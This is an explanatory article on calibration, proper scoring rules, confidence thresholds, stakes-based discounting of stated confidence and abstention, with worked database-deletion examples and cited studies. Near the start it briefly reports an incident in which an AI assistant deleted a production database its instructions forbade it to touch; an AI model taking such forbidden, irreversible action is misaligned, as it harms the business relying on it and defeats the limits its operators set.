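# Lowering stated confidence before high-risk actions: calibration, required confidence and abstention

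## What does it mean to state a confidence, and when is it calibrated?

A stated confidence is the probability an agent reports that a claim is true or that an action will succeed. For example, a forecaster might give rain a 70% chance, or a program might report that it is 97% sure before it alters a file. People and other programs use the number to decide whether to go ahead. Many people feel that the agent should state a slightly lower number, out of caution, when going ahead could do serious or permanent harm, but whether it should depends on what the number is supposed to mean.

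Suppose an operator, human or software, is about to irreversibly delete some old database tables that nothing seems to use any more. If the deletion succeeds, the gain is 1 unit. If it fails, the loss is 19 units. Doing nothing yields 0. The operator is 97% confident of success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on) although its instructions forbade this.

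The operator's *credence* is the degree of belief the operator actually holds. The *stated confidence*, written c, is what the operator writes in the change request. The two usually agree, but an operator with a credence of 97% might write 90% to be safe, or 99% to get the request approved. The remaining 3% may reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more checking would remove, or irreducible uncertainty, which is due to chance and would remain. The *stakes* are the gain from success and the loss from failure, each compared with not acting. *Abstention* means declining to act or handing the case to someone else. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) treats abstention as one more available action, which may bring its own loss, though in the database example it brings none. The *required confidence* is the lowest confidence at which acting is at least as good as not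 acting. Here it is 95%, slightly below the operator's credence of 97%, because at 95% the expected gain of 0.95 equals the expected loss of 0.05 × 19.

The meaning of a stated confidence also depends on which event it refers to. In the database example, 97% is the operator's confidence that the whole change will work. Deleting tables may take a dozen steps, and an operator could be sure of each step but unsure of the whole. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent's confidence at any step should track the probability that the entire task will succeed, given everything so far. Multiplying the confidences for the separate steps won't reliably give that probability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show why with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 25%. If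 both steps succeed only when the same coin toss lands heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds.

### Calibration

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidences match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence should come true. Suppose the operator has logged 200 earlier changes, with the confidence the agent stated before each one.

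| Stated confidence | Changes | Successes | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 97% | 100 | 97 | 97% |

This operator is perfectly calibrated. Had only 90 of the last 100 changes succeeded, the operator would have been overconfident at 97%.

Calibration is a property of a record of many predictions, so a single failure at 97% confidence doesn't show that an operator is miscalibrated. A calibrated operator should fail about three times in a hundred at that level. Because failures are so rare, calibration is hard to check at the top of the scale. An operator whose true success rate is 95% still has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least 97 times in 100 attempts. When the required confidence is 95%, 100 attempts are therefore too few to tell whether an operator who states 97% really meets the requirement.

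If a predictor is calibrated, its probabilities can be taken at face value when choosing an action. Simeone proves that treating them as the true probabilities, and choosing the action with the highest expected value, does at least as well on average as any other policy based only on those probabilities. This doesn't guarantee a good choice in any particular case, and even the best such policy may be quite poor.

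### Discrimination

In the log above, 167 of the 200 changes (83.5%) succeeded. If a second forecaster knew only this base rate and stated 83.5% confidence before every change, they would also be perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence would match the success rate. But their forecasts wouldn't help distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones.

The second forecaster's confidence never reaches the required 95%, so someone who follows that forecaster never acts and ends with 0 units. Someone who follows the operator acts on the 100 changes rated at 97% and ends with 97 − 3 × 19 = 40 units. Acting on all 200 would have lost 460. The operator also shows *discrimination*, which is separate from calibration and means tending to give higher confidence to the cases that turn out right. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence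 than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The operator scores about 0.79 and the base-rate forecaster 0.5, the same as guessing.

Real systems can become better calibrated without getting better at discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues had 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, work as agents on two sets of tasks and rate their own confidence when they finished. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

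Moderate confidence is also no sign of calibration. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising AI agent reviewed other agents' data analyses and estimated how many of 100 slightly different reruns would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis. Their correlation with the reruns' actual results was only 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none, so a reader could learn almost nothing from this hedging.

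### Scoring a record

The most common single score for probabilities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the stated confidence, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecast of 97% that comes true adds (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 to the sum, and one that fails adds 0.97² = 0.9409. In the operator's log, the 97% group therefore adds 97 × 0.0009 + 3 × 0.9409 = 2.91. By the same arithmetic, the 80% group adds 8 and the 60% group adds 12. Dividing the total of 22.91 by 200 gives a score of 0.115, compared with 0.138 for the base-rate forecaster.

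Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the gap between them comes entirely from discrimination. Lin and colleagues describe the standard way of splitting the score, into a reliability term that vanishes under perfect calibration, a resolution term that improves as the forecaster separates easy cases from hard ones, and a term fixed by the base rate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made a similar comparison with ten real rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so those figures are double the modern ones.)

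Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine animal classifications in five bins, two of which are empty:

- Between 40% and 60% there are two predictions, with average confidence 0.545 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.045.
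- Between 60% and 80% there are four, with 0.6875 and 0.75, a gap of 0.0625.
- Above 80% there are three, with 0.867 and 0.667, a gap of 0.2.

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.104. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give about 0.18, so an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the bins. ECE also ignores discrimination, so the base-rate forecaster gets a perfect 0.

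A worse problem for high-stakes action is that an average can hide the one gap that matters. If only 90 of the 100 changes rated at 97% in the log had succeeded, with the other two groups as before, the ECE would be 0.035, which looks small. But those are the changes the operator acts on, and the result would be 90 − 10 × 19, a loss of 100 units instead of a gain of 40. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that high-risk applications may want to look at the largest gap in any bin instead. That is better, but the operator needs to know the gap at and above the required confidence.

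### Why a good score rewards honesty

Brier worried that forecasters would learn to game the scoring system by forecasting something other than what they think will happen. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their actual credence. The rule is *strictly proper* if any other report would worsen their expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956.

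The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Let q be the forecaster's credence and c the report. The forecaster expects a penalty of (1 − c)² with probability q, and c² with probability 1 − q:

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when c = q, so reporting a number above or below one's credence raises the expected penalty. With a credence of 97%, the operator expects a penalty of 0.0291 for reporting 97%, 0.0300 for reporting 100% and 0.0340 for reporting 90%.

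Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, without the square. The operator would then expect a penalty of 0.058 for honestly reporting 97% and only 0.030 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that a payment rule with this sort of defect gives the forecaster "an incentive to lie".

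That calculation does not use the loss of 19. Under a proper score, the best report depends only on the credence, whether a failed change would lose 19 units or 19,000. But this holds only for a forecaster who cares only about the score. An operator who expects to be blamed for a failed deletion also cares about avoiding blame, and the Brier score does little to deter them from understating their confidence, because reporting 90% instead of 97% adds only 0.0049 to the expected penalty per forecast.

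### Two meanings of "discounting confidence"

An operator who holds a credence of 97% but writes down 90% is misreporting. Sometimes, though, it is right to lower the credence itself from 97% to 90%. The phrase "discounting one's confidence" covers both cases.

In the first case, the operator finds in the log that only 90 of the last 100 changes rated at 97% succeeded, so 90% is the better estimate. This is an *evidence-based discount*, a reduction made because the estimate is known or expected to be too high. A correct discount improves calibration, and the credence should come down along with the report. Such discounts can be large. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports AI agents that predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. The practice is also old. Brier examined 85 rain forecasts, found that it rained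 no more than half the time in any probability band, even the 80% to 100% band, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

In the second case, the log shows that the operator's ratings are calibrated, since changes rated at 97% have succeeded 97% of the time. The operator writes 90% anyway, because a failure would mean a loss of 19. This is a *stakes-based discount*: a reduction made only because an error would do serious harm. If the operator makes a habit of it, changes rated at 90% will keep succeeding 97% of the time, and the ratings will become underconfident.

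A simple test usually separates an evidence-based discount from a stakes-based one. The test is to consider the same change, with the same evidence about whether it will work, on a throwaway copy of the database where failure does no harm. An evidence-based discount still applies there, because the log shows the same poor record, but a stakes-based discount disappears. The test needs some care because high stakes can themselves be evidence. Live databases tend to have more programs depending on them than test copies do. If changes to them fail more often for that reason, a lower number for the live database is evidence-based, even if the stakes prompted the operator to stop and check.

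The operator can also be cautious without changing the stated confidence. If the loss from a failure would be 49 instead of 19, the required confidence rises from 95% to 98%, so the operator still reports 97% but now abstains. The change request then keeps the chance that the change works separate from the confidence required to try it, whereas a stakes-based discount mixes the two. A colleague whose partial backup would limit the loss to 14 needs a little over 93% and can use the reported 97%. If the operator had lowered the report to 90% out of caution, that colleague would abstain too, unable to tell from the figure that it had been lowered.

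## When the stakes rise, should the confidence fall or the required confidence rise?

For a single decision, lowering the stated confidence can produce the same action as raising the required confidence. The two methods are no longer equivalent if someone else uses the stated confidence, or if someone adjusts for the stakes twice.

### Deriving the required confidence

In the database example, success gains 1 unit and failure loses λ units, where λ, the *penalty ratio*, is the loss from a failed action divided by the gain from a successful one. An operator with confidence c who goes ahead can expect, on average,

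$$c - (1-c)\lambda$$

units. Going ahead is at least as good as holding back when this is zero or more, which means c(1 + λ) ≥ λ. The required confidence is therefore

$$\tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a correct deletion gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 19, the required confidence is 19/20, or 95%. At 97% confidence, the deletion has an expected value of 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40 units. The table below keeps the operator's confidence at 97% and changes only the loss.

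| Penalty ratio λ | Required confidence τ | Tolerable chance of failure | Value of acting at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.85 |
| 19 | 95% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 49 | 98% | 2% | −0.50 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% | −29.00 |

The tolerable chance of failure is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty ratio. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) applies the same formula in manufacturing, where an inspector approves a dimension of a part only if its estimated probability of failure is no higher than this limit. As λ rose from 1 to 50, the rule approved fewer dimensions. Almost all the verdicts that changed were for dimensions close to the old cut-off.

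The derivation assumes that the units capture everything the operator cares about and that the operator wants the best average result. A risk-averse agent, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, may need another rule. Simeone shows that an agent that maximises the average needs to retain nothing from the evidence except the probabilities of the possible states. The agent takes the stakes into account afterwards, when it compares actions.

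### When holding back has its own costs

Holding back can also cost something, and the cost may depend on whether the action would have worked. Let a₁ and a₀ be the payoffs from acting when the action would succeed and when it would fail, and let n₁ and n₀ be the payoffs from not acting in the same two cases. Comparing the two averages gives

$$\tau = \frac{n_0 - a_0}{(n_0 - a_0) + (a_1 - n_1)}$$

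The top line is what acting loses, compared with holding back, if the action fails. The other bracket is what acting gains if it succeeds. The ratio of the loss to the gain is λ, so the threshold is still λ/(1 + λ). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the formula for classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), using costs instead of payoffs. Both brackets must be positive. Otherwise one option is at least as good as the other at any confidence, and there is no threshold.

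In Elkan's credit card example, the confidence a bank needs to approve a payment rises with the amount, even if the evidence is the same. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. For a $100 payment, the bank needs to be 120/142, or about 85%, sure that the payment is legitimate. For a $1,000 payment, it needs to be 1,020/1,060, or about 96%, sure. The bank should therefore approve a payment that is 90% likely to be legitimate at $100 but refuse it at $1,000, without lowering its 90% estimate.

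Elkan also warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines, and phrases like "ten times worse" make this mistake easy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) considers automatic actions where a wrong one costs as much as ten human reviews. Compared with a review, a correct action saves the cost of one review and a wrong one adds the cost of nine, so λ is 9 and the required confidence is 90%. This is a case of Chow's rule, the classic rule for handing over doubtful cases. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, study code review where approving a faulty patch costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one. There λ is 10, and the required confidence is 10/11, about 91%.

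A correctly derived threshold still works badly when a model's confidence is miscalibrated. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a calibrated model with the 90% threshold had a loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 achieved by a threshold fitted to past data. A miscalibrated model with the same threshold had a loss of 0.99, hardly better than sending every item to a reviewer. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in emergency triage. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a calibrated model should refer any patient whose risk is at least 1/6. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so the study chose for each model the cut-off that minimised the loss on its own scale.

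### How a lower number can produce the same decision

Suppose the operator's software acts on anything at 50% or above and nobody can change that. The operator can still get the right action by lowering the number in a particular way. Convert the confidence to odds, c/(1 − c), divide by λ, and convert back:

$$c' = \frac{c}{c + \lambda(1-c)}$$

A confidence of 97% means odds of about 32.3 to 1. Dividing by 19 leaves 1.70 to 1, which is a c′ of about 0.63. That is above 0.5, so the software acts. A confidence of 95% gives a c′ of exactly 0.5, and any lower confidence gives less. The stakes-based discount therefore leads to the same decisions as the 95% requirement, whatever the operator's confidence.

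Of all the changes that receive a score of 0.63, 97% will still work, so the score isn't the chance of success. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, prove a general theorem showing that a prediction trained to reflect the stakes is an expected utility, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. Here the expected gain from going ahead is 0.97 and the expected loss is 0.57, so the score is the gain divided by their total of 1.54, or 0.63. With the same evidence, the same change would score 0.40 if the loss from failure were 49, and 0.97 if it were 1.

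The operator's log gives a concrete example of this. Of the 100 changes rated at 97%, 97 succeeded and 3 failed. If each failure is entered 19 times, the log has 97 successes and 57 failures, a success rate of 63%. Machine learning engineers routinely do the same with training data, by copying the examples on which an error would be more serious or giving them more weight. Elkan worked out the correct multiplier, which is τ/(1 − τ), or λ, for a program that uses a 50% threshold. But he recommended training on the original data and using the resulting probabilities to make the decision, because rebalancing did little to improve the standard methods he examined.

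Anyone who knows that the operator divided the odds by 19 can multiply them by 19 to recover the 97%. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, recover likelihoods in a similar way from a pneumonia detector trained with weighted errors. But readers can't reverse a vague discount made "to be on the safe side", because they don't know its size.

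Weighting errors by their stakes during training can also make a model's predictions worse in ways that no later conversion repairs. Autor and colleagues trained image classifiers in two ways. In the first, they counted errors on a chosen class, such as pneumonia in chest X-rays, 99 times as heavily during training. In the second, they trained normally and applied the weight of 99 to the finished predictions. On average the second method did better in every application, even on the weighted loss used to train the first. For pneumonia, its weighted loss was about 7% lower. The gain in the final classifications was smaller, and for two of the chest conditions there was none.

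The paper attributes this to heavy weights, which push the predictions close together. With a weight of 99, a 10% chance of pneumonia becomes 92% and a 50% chance becomes 99%, so the program gains little by learning to tell patients with these two risks apart.

### Counting the stakes twice

Most people who lower their stated confidence out of caution take off a few points, rather than dividing the odds by λ and comparing the result with 50%. Whoever makes the decision then applies the usual requirement. Suppose the operator lowers 97% to 92%, and the required confidence for live databases is still 95%. The change doesn't go ahead, and the operator loses the 0.40 units it was worth. Over the 100 changes in the log, the whole gain of 40 units is lost.

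The five-point reduction makes the test stricter than it may appear. If the operator subtracts five points from every confidence, only a change certain to work can reach 95%. If the operator instead divides all odds by 2.8, the factor that turns 97% into 92%, a change needs a true confidence of about 98.2% to pass. That requirement would be right for a loss of about 53 units, but the loss is still 19.

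In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, using data from 3,369 women, about a fifth of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained some models on the original data and others on data rebalanced so that malignant and benign cases were equally common, a usual remedy when a model misses too many cancers. Rebalancing didn't make the models better at distinguishing malignant from benign tumours. The rebalanced models detected more cancers at the default 50% threshold, but the models trained on the original data detected about as many when the threshold was lowered to 19%.

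The harm appeared when the researchers used the rebalanced models with thresholds based on the drawbacks of treatment. Equalising the classes multiplies the estimated odds of cancer by about 4.2, so a woman with a 10% risk would get an estimate of 32% and cross a 30% threshold. At thresholds of 30% or more, following these models was worse than treating nobody. Engineers usually rebalance to help the model detect the rare class and may not think of it as caution, but it has already raised the risk estimate when the doctor applies a threshold that also allows for the harm of a missed cancer.

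Evidence is mixed on how well recalibration can repair such a number. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that one standard recalibration step returned tree-based models to roughly their original calibration, but *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-evaluation of clinical models, cites findings that recalibration did not fully remove the overestimates.

Caution can also enter more than twice. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised US agencies for making a cautious assumption at every step when they estimated cancer risks. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the estimate comes out 32 times too high. Similarly, if five people in a chain of approval each double the odds of failure, the operator's 97% falls to about 50%.

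When an assessor multiplies several uncertain quantities and uses a high percentile for each, the result sits at a still higher percentile of the final risk. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this "creeping safety". With three independent lognormal quantities of equal spread, setting each at its 95th percentile produces about the 99.8th. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* describes how this can override a deliberate policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already decided how much cancer risk could remain after cleaning up a toxic site, and what share of people could exceed it, but its guidance on calculating exposure distorted those criteria.

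Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious objection is that uneven exaggeration distorts priorities. If every estimate were 32 times too high, an agency could still rank the risks. In practice the exaggeration varies, so the agency may regulate a small risk strictly and neglect a larger one, which may leave the public less safe.

One reply appears in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. Uncertainty about a risk is often lopsided, with a long tail of high values that pulls up the average. If the middle estimate is X and could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, the average is about 14X and the 90th percentile about 19X, so a figure that looks very cautious may be close to the average. This is a good reason to avoid the middle estimate, but the correction is based on evidence and would apply just as much if the harm were trivial.

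### When other people use the number

A colleague may also use the operator's change request to plan backups. For that, the colleague needs to know how often changes fail, whatever the operator's attitude to deletion. If the request states 92%, the colleague will prepare for 8 failures in every hundred changes when there will be about 3.

Readers with different stakes have the same problem, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued with the example of a vaccine. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that someone with a calibrated score knows how to move the threshold when the stakes change. A score that is right only at a single cut-off is enough for one fixed decision, but it may be "wildly unreliable" at other cut-offs.

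Under the Brier score, stating 92% with a credence of 97% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) notes that the Brier score aggregates many yes-or-no decisions with different costs, and one can use this to see who pays. Scale each reader's payoffs so that the gain and the loss add up to 1. A reader whose required confidence is t then gains 1 − t from success and loses t from failure, so acting on a change that works 97% of the time is worth 0.97 − t. Seeing 92% instead of 97% changes the decision only for readers with t between 0.92 and 0.97. Average what they forgo over all readers, with t spread evenly from 0 to 1, and double it to match the scale of the Brier score:

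$$2\int_{0.92}^{0.97}(0.97 - t)\,dt = (0.97-0.92)^2 = 0.0025$$

The figure is small because 95% of these imaginary readers would have done the same thing either way. The operator, whose required confidence is 95%, is among the other 5%. For the operator, multiplying the difference of 0.02 by the total of 20 units at stake gives 0.40 again.

### The case for lowering the number anyway

The discount is most justified when the operator cannot change the required confidence. Suppose a deployment program carries out any change rated at 90% or higher, where success gains 1 unit and failure loses 19. If the operator honestly enters 93%, the program goes ahead with a deletion worth 0.93 − 0.07 × 19 = −0.40 units. To prevent this, the operator can divide the odds by 19/9, the ratio of the odds the program should require to the odds it does require. The program then makes the right decision at every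 level of confidence. For example, it stops when 93% is lowered to 86% and goes ahead when 97% is lowered to 94%.

However, lowering the stated confidence can't do better than using a calibrated number with the right threshold. Simeone's proof covers probabilities that are already calibrated, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for scores that need calibrating first. The operator can at best match that policy, and only by knowing both the program's threshold and the true stakes. Lowering the confidence also causes problems once somebody fixes the real fault, which is the program's threshold. If an engineer raises the threshold to 95%, the adjusted 94% no longer passes and good changes are blocked.

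In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss such a mismatch can cause. Their language model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was supposed to protect, and the robot went ahead only if the predicted chance of an accident was below a fixed threshold. The model was accurate at first, but further training on comparisons between possible outcomes inflated its accident probabilities while the threshold stayed the same. The robot then skipped pushes that were safe enough, which lowered utility by about 3 percentage points per decision, or 1 to 2 points in situations outside the training set. Choosing a new threshold recovered the loss but required the true accident rates, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. The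 training method caused this distortion, but inflating the probabilities out of prudence would affect decisions at a fixed threshold in the same way. If accidents were harmful enough, skipping the extra pushes could even raise utility.

An agent that knows the stakes may also lower its stated confidence by the wrong amount, or raise it instead. Kudum and colleagues showed four AI code reviewers the same patches under two policies. One treated both kinds of error as equally bad. The other treated approving a faulty patch as ten times as bad and stated the resulting cut-off. The reviewers' stated probabilities of failure changed by 14 to 17 points on average, but only 2 to 7 points of that exceeded the variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt. For one reviewer, this excess was too uncertain to establish. On average, three of the four stated a lower risk of failure when approving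 a faulty patch was treated as worse.

Their decisions under the 10:1 policy lost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per software issue, when rejecting every patch would have lost 1. The researchers then applied the 10:1 cut-off to the probabilities the same reviewers had stated under equal costs, and the losses fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. Those probabilities were still too weak to be useful, since at most 2% of patches passed the cut-off. But the comparison supports asking for the probability first and applying the costs afterwards. Kudum and colleagues add that teams may store these probabilities or pass them on to others with different costs, which only works if the probabilities describe the patch alone.

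A person who ignores the stakes is harder to correct for than a program that does, because people don't respond to a stated confidence in a fixed way. If a manager approves anything that sounds likely, the operator can report 86% instead of 93% to try to prevent approval. But the operator doesn't know the manager's threshold, and a manager who notices the habit may start adding the seven points back.

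Experiments show that distorting an AI system's stated confidence can help the people who use it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to an AI system's advice and adjusted its displayed confidence accordingly. People gave better final answers when the displayed confidence was higher than it should have been. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. Those who practised with an underconfident display were better calibrated when they later worked alone, while those who practised with a calibrated display were not. In both studies the useful adjustment depended on how people react to stated confidence, and neither supports a general rule of stating lower confidence when an error would do more harm.

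The National Academies' paper defends caution with a more everyday example. Someone who asks how long the taxi to the airport takes wants a generous figure, since missing the flight is worse than waiting at the gate. That seems right for a travel time, which could take many values. Anyone planning with a single figure has to pick one, and the consequences of being early or late should affect the choice. But a deletion either works or fails, and 97% confidence already describes that uncertainty completely. The counterpart of leaving early for the airport is to require 95% confidence before deleting anything.

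## How does an agent decide which cases to leave alone?

An operator with many changes to consider can make the ones most likely to work and leave the others alone. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. The operator gives each case a score, usually the stated confidence, then acts on every case at or above a chosen cut-off and abstains on the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases the operator acts on, and the *selective error rate* is the share of those cases that go wrong.

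Here are ten past changes, sorted by the confidence the operator stated beforehand. The last two columns show what the coverage and selective error rate would have been with the cut-off at each row.

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | worked | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | worked | 20% | 0% |
| 97% | worked | 30% | 0% |
| 95% | worked | 40% | 0% |
| 92% | failed | 50% | 20% |
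| 90% | worked | 60% | 16.7% |
| 85% | worked | 70% | 14.3% |
| 75% | failed | 80% | 25% |
| 70% | worked | 90% | 22.2% |
| 60% | failed | 100% | 30% |

With the cut-off at 95%, the operator makes four changes and all of them work. Lowering the cut-off to 92% adds a fifth change, which fails. Lowering it further to 85% adds two successes, which reduces the error rate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 7. If a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 19, the four changes made at 95% gain 4 units in total, and the seven made at 85% lose 13.

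A *risk-coverage curve* plots the selective error rate against coverage. In this example the curve stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20%, falls to 14.3%, jumps to 25%, dips slightly and ends at 30%, the error rate of an operator who never abstains. With thousands of cases the curve would be smoother. It would stay near 30% throughout if the scores were random, and at zero up to 70% coverage before rising if they were perfect.

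El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this trade-off and analysed it for problems without noise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, split the gap between a real curve and the perfect one into parts caused by irreducible uncertainty, a model that is too simple, scores that rank the cases badly, too little data, imperfect training, and new cases that differ from the training cases.

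### Chow's rule

The classic rule for setting the threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. Under this rule, the machine calculates the probability of each character and reports the most likely one only if its probability p reaches a threshold. Otherwise it rejects the character. If a wrong reading has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of r, reporting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the threshold is 1 − r.

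To decide whether to answer or abstain, an agent only needs to know whether p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining. The agent should then answer whenever p is above 0.8, and learning whether p is also above 0.88 or 0.96 wouldn't change that decision.

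In 1970 Chow proved that his rule, which uses a single threshold for all classes, gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections, but the proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives each class its own threshold. This helps when a program's probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another. A single threshold then accepts doubtful cases of the first class and rejects good cases of the second, and moving it can't fix both problems. On images of farmland with five types of ground cover, separate thresholds were more accurate than Chow's rule at every rejection rate tested, up to 20%. The comparison favors the separate thresholds, though, because the researchers tuned them on the same test data.

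### What it costs to hand a case over

Chow's rule carries over directly to an AI agent that can either act or pass the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the rule for this choice. The agent should act when

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of an error} < \text{cost of handing over}$$

and escalate otherwise. If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the agent should act above 75%. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, whichever way it goes. An agent that understates its confidence by five points will escalate cases between 75% and 80% that it should have handled itself.

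In their model the person's choice counts as correct by definition, and the only cost of escalating is the person's labour. In practice people make mistakes too, and the case has to wait for them. Let h be the chance that the person gets the case wrong. Then

$$\text{cost of handing over} = \text{labour} + \text{delay} + h \times \text{cost of an error}$$

For example, a hospital program that reads scans might assign a loss of 20 units to a wrong reading and 1 to a radiologist's time. With a perfect radiologist and no delay, the program should act when its confidence is above 95%. If the delay adds 0.4 and the radiologist is wrong 3% of the time, a handover has an expected loss of 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2, and the threshold falls to 90%. Here h has to be the radiologist's error rate on the scans the program hands over, which are probably harder than average. If the radiologist gets 10% of those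 wrong, the expected loss rises to 3.4 and the threshold falls to 83%.

The harm from handing over a case also depends on how many cases are handed over. Fumera and colleagues note that dealing with many rejected cases usually takes too much time. As the queue grows, each new case waits longer, which increases the harm from delay and should lower the threshold.

Sometimes nobody else is there to take the case, so nothing happens if the agent abstains. If leaving a scan unread would do 12 units of harm, because a sick patient goes home untreated, the program should act whenever its confidence is above 40%. Abstaining whenever the stakes are high would be a bad policy here, because abstaining can also do serious harm.

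### Learning to defer

The rule above uses one value of h for every case, but people are better at some cases than others. Suppose the program is 80% sure about each of two scans, and the radiologist is right 95% of the time on scans like the first and 70% of the time on scans like the second. If a wrong reading means a loss of 20 units, the expected loss when the program reads either scan itself is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Handing a scan over adds 1.4 for labour and delay, so the expected loss is 1.4 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.4 for the first scan and 1.4 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 for the second. The program should therefore hand over the first scan and read the second itself, even though it is equally sure about both.

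*Learning to defer* means training a program to make this comparison. The program learns from past cases that record both the true answer and the person's decision, then estimates whether it or the person is more likely to be right on a new case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples. This approach needs more data than a simple cut-off, and what the program learns about one radiologist may not hold for another.

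### Choosing an error rate instead of a cost

All of this assumes that someone can quantify the harm from a wrong answer and from abstaining. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that this is always possible, giving the example of an autopilot that must decide when to return control to the driver. They prefer to set an acceptable error rate and have the classifier answer as many cases as it can within that limit.

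*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that the two approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, as does a third that fixes the coverage and minimises the errors. The best strategy under all three is to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some cut-off.

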